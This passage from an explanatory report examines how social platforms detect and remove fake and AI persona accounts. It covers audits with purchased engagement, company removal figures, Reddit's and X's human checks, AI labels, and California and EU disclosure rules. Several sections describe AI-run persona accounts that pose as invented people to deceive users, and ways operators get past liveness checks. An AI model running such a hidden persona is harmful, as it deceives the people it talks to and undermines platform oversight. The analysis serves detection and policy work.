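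Some removals also take much longer than five days or five weeks. In the 2024 round, the researchers rechecked accounts they had reported in the 2022 study. Only 11.3% were still active on X, compared with 82% to 95% on YouTube and TikTok. In the 2021 test, Bay and Fredheim found that 55% of the accounts that had interacted with their posts on Twitter were gone after four weeks. Early the next year, Twitter told them that 90% were gone.

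Reports from a specialist organisation can be much more effective. Democracy Reporting International, a research group based in Berlin, found 735 TikTok accounts that impersonated parties or candidates in five elections in 2024 and 2025. TikTok removed 78.9% of them after the group reported them. Impersonation of a known politician is easier to verify than a purchased like, and TikTok may take such reports more seriously around an election.

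### Why a removal rate is not a detection rate

In the German part of that work, TikTok removed most of the impersonating accounts but detected few of them itself. It had removed 112 by 18 February 2025, shortly before the federal election, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Scroll for a Fake*. The report's percentages imply that the group had found 138 in all, so the removal rate was 81%. But TikTok removed 96 of the 112 only after the group reported them. It found the other 16, or 12% of the total, without that help. The true detection rate may be somewhat higher, because TikTok might later have caught some of the reported accounts itself.

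A platform can also detect an account without removing it. Reddit's filters shadowbanned 21 of the Zurich researchers' 34 accounts but did not delete them. TikTok could similarly detect that an account sells likes, then cancel the likes but keep the account. The centre would count that as a failure to remove the account, but could not tell from its test whether TikTok had failed to detect it.

The test leaves out accounts that a platform blocks very early. For example, a platform might block 600 of a seller's 1,000 fake accounts before they deliver anything, then remove 40 of the other 400. The researchers would measure a removal rate of 10%, although the platform had stopped 64% of the accounts. Early blocking does happen, as when Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended accounts that the centre tried to create automatically.

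Slower delivery may be another sign of blocking. About 76.5% of the engagement arrived within 72 hours in 2025, down from 96% in 2024. But it arrived fastest on TikTok and Instagram, the two platforms with the lowest removal rates, so early blocking is unlikely to explain their results for ordinary posts.

The test also has no control group of real users, so it does not measure how many people each platform wrongly removed. VKontakte's 96% removal rate therefore does not show that it can reliably tell fake accounts from real ones.

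### What fake accounts and engagement cost

Prices offer an indirect check on the removal figures. A platform that removes many fake accounts forces sellers to replace them, which should make fake engagement there more expensive. The researchers compare the total price of 100 likes, 100 comments, 100 followers and 1,000 views on each platform. In 2025, this basket cost the most on X, where its price had risen since 2024, and the least on Bluesky. X's high removal rate probably contributed to the rise. But the price of views on X fell, and €10 bought 156,000 of them.

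Comments cost several times more than likes or views. Sellers have needed more labour to produce them, according to the centre's reports. A language model can now do much of that work, so a sharp fall in the price of comments would be a sign that sellers were using one.

The accounts are cheap too. In the 2025 price comparison, a fake account cost 0.8 cents on Instagram, 1.3 on X, 7.2 on TikTok, 8.6 on Facebook and 71.5 on VKontakte. Dividing each price by the share of accounts that survived five weeks gives a rough cost per lasting account:

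> cost per surviving account = price / (1 − removal rate)

On X, this is about 7 cents (1.3 / 0.18), almost the same as the 7.5 cents on TikTok (7.2 / 0.96). On VKontakte it is almost €18, and on Instagram only 1 cent. X's accounts are very cheap, but they are removed so often that keeping one costs about as much as on TikTok, where accounts hardly ever disappear. The calculation assumes that the accounts in the price lists are the same kind as those that delivered the likes, which may not be true.

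The price of a fake account includes the phone number needed to register it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks what sellers charge to verify a fake account by text message on more than 500 platforms. Average prices were 8 US cents for Facebook, 10 for X and Instagram, and 11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, according to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025). At these prices, phone verification is hardly a barrier to anyone with a budget.

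The exact cost of the centre's own purchases is unclear, because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give a total of €252 both for the engagement on ordinary posts and for the test with adverts, but the amounts are small either way. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined the payments and could trace four of the ten to a seller. One of these sellers had received about $265,000 in 681 payments over 26 months, so the trade has regular customers.

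### How far the results apply to AI personas

Most of the accounts in the centre's test were amplifiers. They delivered likes, shares, views and short comments to order, and did not have to hold a conversation or keep up a life story. The 82% removal rate on X within five weeks therefore may not apply to AI persona accounts.

There are good reasons to expect a lower removal rate for AI personas. According to Bay and Fredheim, simple bots cost a few cents and their owners expect to lose them quickly. More elaborate accounts, which need some human control, can cost several hundred dollars and often stay online for years. Radivojevic and colleagues cite older research in which Twitter suspended many fake followers but more than 95% of more complex spambots survived. AI personas also don't need to like thousands of strangers' posts, the behaviour that makes amplifiers conspicuous. The newer fake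 accounts in Cyabra's analysis, which comment under popular posts, would enter the centre's sample only if sellers used them to fill orders.

A persona risks detection in one more way, since the real people it talks to may complain about it. Neither the Notre Dame team nor the centre could measure the effect of such complaints, because both deliberately avoided contact with ordinary users. A realistic test would have to include the behaviour that matters most here, deceiving people in conversation, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit.

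Platforms also objected to Bay and Fredheim that small purchases fall below their thresholds and that they concentrate on manipulation likely to do harm. Bay and Fredheim replied that serious operators also spread their activity over many accounts and posts, apparently to stay below the same thresholds. X's results support this reply, because they show that a platform can catch accounts used in small operations. The objection is still partly reasonable, because a platform might act faster against a fake account that was deceiving voters than against one that had liked a harmless post.

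The centre's small test of automated AI posting comes closer to testing AI personas. The researchers got AI-written posts onto all seven platforms without human help and compared them with posts that people had made. They divided the two kinds equally between their accounts and ordered the same amount of fake engagement for each. The engagement reached the AI posts faster on X and Instagram, and the human posts faster on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte.

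Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take this as a sign that the last three are better at spotting AI-generated manipulation. The inference is weak because the speed of delivery depends on the sellers as well as the platform, the pattern differs between platforms, and the test involved only 126 posts, counting both kinds.

The researchers had four accounts of their own on each of seven platforms, 28 in all. Two months after the start, Bluesky had removed all four and X had removed two, in both cases for inauthentic behaviour. If no other platform removed any, the total was 6 of 28 (21%). The accounts had also received large amounts of fake engagement, which may have led to their removal, so the removals do not show that Bluesky or X recognised AI writing. The accounts also did not try to win an audience by talking to people.

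The amplifiers still matter for AI personas because an operator can buy likes to make a new persona look popular. For customers other than the researchers, the accounts that the centre tracked in 2025 mostly promoted commercial content, such as cryptocurrency scams, but they also boosted political or military content on every platform except Instagram. Removing amplifiers makes this false popularity harder to buy, even if the platform never finds the persona.

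### TikTok's reply and later audits

TikTok was the only platform to answer the centre's questions about the 2025 results. It said it combats fake accounts and engagement with dedicated teams, machine-learning models and monitoring of the account resale market. It said its internal figures also showed improvement, and it pointed to the higher removal of fake engagement in the centre's test. It attributed trends in manipulation to the wider market and to attackers' changing methods.

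The centre's figures support TikTok's claim about engagement, though how strongly depends on which of the two figures is correct. They show no similar improvement for accounts, whose removal rate rose from 3% to 4%. TikTok also removed the fake activity from a sample of posts the researchers sent it, but left it on the posts they had not sent. So TikTok could remove this activity once someone pointed it out, but its routine checks had either missed it or not treated it as serious enough to remove.

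No comparable removal test seems to have appeared between the centre's January 2026 report and early December. The centre published *Beyond Spam Bots* in April. According to EPDE (2026), a network of election-monitoring groups, the paper treats amplification by customised systems built on language models as the main concern about manipulated online conversations.

AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* is the closest independent check on AI-run accounts. It followed automated accounts that post AI-generated content on TikTok and concluded that they were escaping moderation. This agrees with TikTok's low removal rate in the centre's test, and the accounts it followed publish AI content instead of selling likes. But an account can attract views with AI-generated videos without having to convince anyone in conversation that it is a particular person.

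## What companies report, and the checks and disclosure rules now in use

Platforms can examine every account they host, but outside auditors can follow only the fake accounts they already know about. In 2026, X and Reddit published figures on the bots and spam they had stopped and began asking suspicious accounts to show that a person was present. Laws in California and the European Union also require some operators to disclose their bots.

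### What the figures count

In July 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that X had removed 42,000 accounts that were "automating replies using chatbots". Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* quotes him as saying that most of them posted empty commentary about AI in the hope of building an audience and then receiving paid promotion offers from AI companies. Bier added that 99.99% of spam on X is economically motivated.

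This figure comes closer than most to counting AI persona accounts, but Bier's description would also cover an account that someone runs in their own name and connects to a chatbot. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quotes a user who was also bothered by accounts that "only occasionally use that kind of automation". A real person may write most of the posts on such an account.

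X has published much larger numbers for bots in general. In April 2026, Bier said X was suspending as many as 208 bots a minute, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026). At that rate, it would suspend 42,000 accounts in under three and a half hours and about 300,000 in a day. But 208 a minute was the rate during a wave of suspensions, and it covered bots of any kind, so it doesn't show how many could hold a conversation.

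Reddit's figures mostly describe activity rather than accounts. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, first gave two of them in June 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), and the company added more in July.

| Figure | What it counts | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| X: 42,000 accounts, July 2026 | Accounts removed for automating replies with chatbots | How many posed as invented people |
| X: up to 208 bots a minute, April 2026 | Suspensions of all kinds of bot | How long that rate lasted |
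| Reddit: 100,000 accounts a day, March 2026 | Average removals of bot accounts | How many used a language model |
| Reddit: up to 23 million spam views a day | Views that spam would have received if Reddit had not blocked it | How many views other spam received |
| Reddit: about 25,000 posts and comments a day | Spam that its newer AI-powered systems stopped | How many accounts wrote it |
| Reddit: nearly 2 million votes a day | Votes that Reddit cancelled as inauthentic | Whether people or software cast them |

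The 23 million figure must be an estimate, because it counts views that never happened. If it covers the same 25,000 posts and comments, each would have received 920 views on average. That average would not be meaningful if Reddit calculated the two figures from different sets of spam, which it may have done.

News outlets also report the same figures differently. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* describes the 23 million views as blocked, while Social Media Today says Reddit is "dealing with" them and treats them as evidence of a significant increase in inauthentic activity. A larger number of blocked views could mean more spam or better blocking. Both outlets report that users' exposure to spam fell by 20%, but Engadget compares the first quarter of 2026 with the previous quarter, while Social Media Today reports a year-on-year fall.

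Reddit has a commercial reason to publish these numbers, because it tells advertisers that its users' opinions are genuine. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) notes that AI chatbots often cite Reddit discussions, which gives marketers a reason to plant favourable comments there. The figures may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check them.

Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X also publish regular transparency reports. Meta's reports give the number of fake accounts it acted on, the share it found before users reported them, and an estimate of the share of active accounts that are fake. TikTok and LinkedIn separate accounts they stopped at registration from those they removed later. X groups its suspensions under platform manipulation and spam. These categories are broad enough to include a spam account that never posted, a fake profile run by a person,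 and an AI persona with 50,000 followers.

### Why a removal count gives no detection rate

To calculate its detection rate, a platform would need to know how many accounts it missed as well as how many it removed. X removed 42,000 accounts. Its detection rate would be 84% if it had missed 8,000 similar accounts, but about 2% if it had missed 2 million. The News International quotes a user who thanked X but felt that "millions more" were left. This is only an impression, but X's figure is not enough to disprove it.

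The share of removed fake accounts that a company found before users reported them can also be mistaken for a detection rate. Suppose a platform has 1,000 fake accounts. The company finds and removes 99 itself, removes one more after a user reports it, and misses 900. It can truthfully say that it found 99% of the removed accounts before users reported them, although it found only about 10% of all the fake accounts on the platform.

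Meta's estimate of the share of active accounts that are fake is more useful, because it includes accounts that Meta has not removed. But the estimate depends on reviewers judging which accounts in a sample are fake. They would count a persona that deceived them as a person, so the estimate is probably least reliable for the accounts that are hardest to detect.

Counts can also rise because operators come back. If someone opens a new account each time X suspends the old one, ten suspensions may represent one spammer. Bier described an operator who changed methods 40 times in six months as X blocked each one. He said X's response time had fallen from months under the old Twitter to between 12 and 18 hours. That is real progress if he is right, but the figure covers only the methods X has noticed, and it may have missed others. In April, Bier had been less hopeful about spam replies aimed at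 cryptocurrency accounts. *80% of Crypto Is Bots* (Okoth, 2026) reports him as saying that no technology could fix them, although X had already purged 1.7 million bots.

Figures on mistakes are even rarer. Reddit said it had cut false positives by more than 40%, according to Social Media Today, but that doesn't show how common they are. A 40% cut could be a fall from 10% to 6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%. For X's July removals, the public evidence on mistakes is an anecdote in Search Engine Journal from a user who received a spam notice, asked for a review and got the account back about 12 hours later.

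Platforms have little need to count AI personas separately, because they can suspend an account for spam or for misrepresenting its owner without establishing whether a person or an AI wrote its posts. The available tests of AI writing are also unreliable on short posts, and a separate count would require deciding how to classify mixed cases, such as a person who runs a fake profile and uses a chatbot for some of its replies.

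Outside researchers used to fill part of this gap. DiResta recalls that on 26 October 2022 Twitter gave a group of them posts from six networks it had removed for targeting the US midterm elections. The researchers' own evidence sometimes supported a platform's description of a network and sometimes did not. She stresses that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", a distinction that also applies to X's August 2026 announcement about Chinese accounts.

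### Reddit's check on suspicious accounts

On 25 March 2026 Huffman announced that Reddit would ask some accounts to confirm that a person was behind them. Reddit starts the check when its systems detect signs of automation. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* gives an account's posting speed as an example. Reddit also planned to use reports from other users, including comments that accuse an account of being a bot. Huffman said the checks would be rare and would not affect most users.

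Reddit then asks the account holder to complete a test. It may restrict an account that fails, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. The company began with passkeys and Face ID and was considering other methods. These methods differ in how much they prove about the account holder.

A passkey is a digital key stored on a phone or computer or in a password manager. To use it, the account holder usually touches a sensor, looks at a camera or enters a code, and the device then answers the website's request. Reddit receives no name or photograph, and it cannot tell from a passkey whether one person is behind 50 accounts. The company says a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something".

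Biometric services can deal with that weakness. Reddit mentioned World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity, which scans a person's body to establish that they have not already registered. The service can then confirm to Reddit that an account belongs to a unique person without revealing who it is. Users have to trust the company that does the scanning and be able and willing to take part.

A government identity document gives the strongest link to a particular person but exposes the most private information. Reddit called this its least preferred method, to be used only where the law requires it, and named Britain and Australia. PPC Land (2026) reports that Reddit intends to design the checks so that the company never receives the identity information. This would protect users if someone stole Reddit's data, but not if someone stole the verifier's data.

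Many Reddit users were still worried. Several told Huffman that they would leave if the site made identity checks compulsory. One said that she lost her Instagram account after the company mistook her for a bot, and that sending videos of herself had not restored it. Others feared that people would report accounts with unpopular views to force them through a check. Huffman did not describe a specific safeguard against this in his post. Some people who use a pseudonym for protection may abandon an account rather than complete a test they do not trust.

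### X's liveness check

X introduced a similar check in October 2026. When its systems detect activity that suggests a bot, X asks the account holder to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint readers. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X also planned a test in which users wave a hand in front of the camera.

A liveness check establishes that a living person is at the sensor rather than, for example, a photograph held up to the camera (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining liveness detection*). A system could correctly conclude that a living person made a video without identifying them or knowing whether they had made another for a different account an hour earlier.

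X's methods differ in what they reveal. With Face ID or Touch ID, the phone compares the face or fingerprint with a stored one and reports only whether they match. A selfie video gives X a recording of the person's face. Waving a hand would be less intrusive, as Hutchinson notes, but it would also be less useful for detecting one person verifying many accounts.

Amnesty International UK's *X's new privacy policy poses 'huge' human rights risks* criticised the 2023 policy that allowed X to collect users' biometric data. X says it runs a separate identity check, which it requires of creators who receive payments and may request after reports of impersonation. Users who accept a liveness check have not necessarily agreed to this identity check.

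Companies handle face data differently. Meta also uses video selfies to confirm identity, comparing them with photographs on the user's profile. In *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?*, Meta promises to delete the numerical descriptions of faces as soon as the comparison ends, whether or not it finds a match. It adds that it may generate them again to make sure the technology works properly. Users largely have to trust companies to keep such promises.

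Meta also uses selfies for an optional badge, launched in July 2026. *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans* (Smith, 2026) presents the badge as a response to scammers who use generative AI. The badge marks accounts that have passed a check, whereas Reddit and X test accounts that look suspicious. It therefore does not depend on detecting the persona first, but it helps only if users notice it and become more careful with accounts that lack one.

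Babbs and Stewardson (2026), in *Meta's new "Facebook Verified" badge*, welcome the badge being free but argue that it falls short of what users should be offered. They want Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, to set objective standards for how robust such schemes must be. Without them, "verified" can mean very different things on different platforms.

### A real person with AI-written posts

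None of these checks shows who writes the posts. A person can pass a check and then let a language model run the account. Reddit openly accepts this. Huffman called AI writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)" and said the company was focusing on whether a real person was behind each account.

X has a stricter rule. Social Media Today reports that Bier warned X would probably suspend an account, and any associated with it, if "a human is not tapping on the screen". But a liveness check shows only that a person was present during the check, not that the same person was operating the account when it posted earlier.

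One person may also run many accounts and be available whenever a platform asks to see a face. Sherwood News describes videos linked to a company in Vietnam in which a person went through dozens of verified X accounts that ran on generative AI, showing how much money each was making. X suspended the company's main account after a user publicised the videos, but at least one of the others still had its blue check mark when the article appeared. That mark came from an older scheme, so the case doesn't test the new check, but it does show that an AI account can have a person available.

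Providing that person can cost little. If an operator has 100 accounts and each faces a one-minute check once a month, the work would cost $5 a month at an invented wage of $3 an hour. The AI-generated replies in the earlier example cost $4 a day, or $120 a month, so the checks would add about 4%. If each check required a different person, the operator would need 100 people willing to show their faces, which is much harder to arrange and more likely to expose the operation.

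Even a weak check can reduce the harm from inaccurate detection software. In the earlier example of a platform with 1,000,000 accounts, the detector flagged 4,500 AI personas and 19,900 people. If the platform suspended them all, only 18% of the suspensions would be correct. Suppose it instead sends every flagged account a check that 95% of the people pass, but only half of the AI personas' operators pass. If it suspends only the accounts that fail, it will suspend 2,250 AI personas and 995 people, and 69% of the suspensions will be correct.

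That gain depends on operators failing more often than ordinary users. If 95% of operators also passed, the platform would suspend only 225 AI accounts along with the same 995 people, and the share of correct suspensions would fall back to 18%. Neither Reddit nor X appears to have published pass rates, so it is unclear which case is more realistic. The pass rate for ordinary users matters just as much, because some will fail for lack of a suitable device and others will ignore the request.

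### Labels on accounts and on posts

Reddit announced its human check together with a wider label for automated accounts. Accounts that use automation in permitted ways carry the label "[App]", and developers can register their bots to receive it. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) explains that Reddit had previously labelled content from apps but would show the label on account profiles from 31 March 2026. Like the label Twitter introduced in 2022, it shows users that an account is automated.

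In November 2026 X showed examples of a system that automatically detects and labels AI-generated posts. The labels would state that AI was involved and give details on why the system had flagged the post. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that creators would be able to dispute a label and that X hoped to use their responses to train the system. He also points out that false positives could annoy creators.

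Neither kind of label can replace the other, as a few typical accounts show.

| Account | Should it have an account label? | Should its posts have an AI label? |
|---|---|---|
| A weather bot that fills in a fixed template | Yes | No |
| A person who illustrates a post with an AI image | No | Yes, on that post |
| An openly automated chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| An AI persona account | Yes, but its operator leaves it off | Yes, if the platform detects the AI content |

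Unlike Reddit's label, X's system does not depend on the operator's honesty. But a label on a post would not reveal that the supposed author does not exist. Readers might reasonably assume that a real nurse had used AI to tidy up her story. The platform could look for accounts whose posts almost all receive the label, though some of those would belong to real people who use AI for everything they write, perhaps because they are posting in a second language.

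A mistaken AI label on one post may embarrass its author, while a mistaken automated label on a person's account gives readers reason to doubt that a person writes its posts. PPC Land describes a borderline case on Reddit, in which a moderator uses a script for repetitive tasks but writes every comment by hand. Such an account might still receive the "[App]" label if it showed signs of automation. Huffman said Reddit would try to distinguish fully automated accounts from those where a person keeps meaningful control.

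Even correct labels have limited effects, since in experiments they have often lowered trust in AI messages without making them less persuasive.

### What California and the EU require

California's bot disclosure law took effect in July 2019. It forbids anyone using a bot to communicate with people in the state from misleading them about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content, if the aim is to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Operators avoid liability by disclosing the bot clearly and conspicuously. The law defines a bot as an automated account where all or substantially all of the posts or actions are not the result of a person.

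Each condition limits which accounts the law covers. An AI persona that recommends a cryptocurrency to Californians could be covered. A persona that posts empty commentary to gain followers, as most of the 42,000 accounts on X did, may not be covered until it starts selling something. The Zurich researchers' accounts on Reddit sold nothing, and few of their arguments concerned an election. An operator who approves or rewrites many of an account's posts could also argue that it is not a bot under the law's definition. The law places no duty on the platforms.

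Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader because it does not require intent to deceive. It divides responsibility between providers, who develop AI systems and put them into service, and deployers, who use them professionally.

| Article 50 duty | Who has it | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI | Provider | It is already obvious |
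| Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read | Provider | The AI only assists with standard editing |
| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | Deployer | Some law enforcement uses |
| Disclose deepfakes, and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | For text, a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

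The first duty fits AI persona accounts best, but it falls on the provider. A company that sells a finished chatbot is clearly a provider. An operator who connects someone else's language model to 100 fake profiles may become the provider of the resulting system, though it is less clear how the definition applies if the operator hides their name.

The duties on deployers also have gaps. The Act defines deepfakes as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events, so a portrait of someone who has never existed may not qualify. A false news report would probably count as text that informs the public, but a personal comment under a journalist's post might not. An operator who reads each comment before publishing it could try to claim the exception for reviewed text, but this would be difficult for an anonymous operator because someone must also accept editorial responsibility.

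Marks in AI-generated text that software can read would help platforms more than readers. If a model marked all its output, a platform could look for the mark without judging the writing style. But information attached to a file is lost when someone copies the text into a reply box, and a statistical pattern in word choice is hard to detect in a short comment. An operator who runs a downloaded model can also remove the marking.

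Most of Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the Act but left in place the duty to inform people about AI systems and the duties on deployers. Its main effect on Article 50 was to give providers whose systems were already on the market before August more time to mark AI-generated content. The compromise that the Parliament and Council reached in May set the new deadline at 2 December 2026, so all four duties now apply.

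Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. No fine or judgment under Article 50 against the operator of a hidden AI persona seems to have become public, which is unsurprising because the article has applied for only four months. California's law has been in force for more than seven years and has no well-known case of this kind either.

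### Whether disclosure rules can reach deceptive operators

Critics of disclosure rules argue that only honest operators will comply, so a weather bot will be labelled while an AI account posing as a widower will not. Honest developers also have to put some effort into registration and labelling that deceptive operators avoid.

A clear ban on undisclosed automation gives platforms and courts grounds to act once someone has found a hidden account. The platform does not have to prove that the account lied about a product or changed anyone's vote, only that it was automated and carried no label. Bier's rule about tapping on the screen works this way, and applies even to people who say they were just experimenting.

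How much these rules help depends on who runs the accounts. A marketing agency with an office in Paris has money and a reputation to lose, and so do its clients. If Bier is right that nearly all spam on X is economically motivated, many operators need someone to pay them, and those payments can leave records. A foreign intelligence service or an anonymous scammer has much less to fear from a fine. The rules mainly let a platform close these operators' accounts, and they can open new ones.

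The objection is therefore strongest for accounts that are hard to detect, because a legal duty cannot be enforced against an account that nobody has identified. A careful operator can also look legitimate by passing a liveness check at low cost. The rules can still deter companies that would otherwise sell AI personas openly, and they settle in advance whether a platform may remove an account whose only offence is pretending to be a person.
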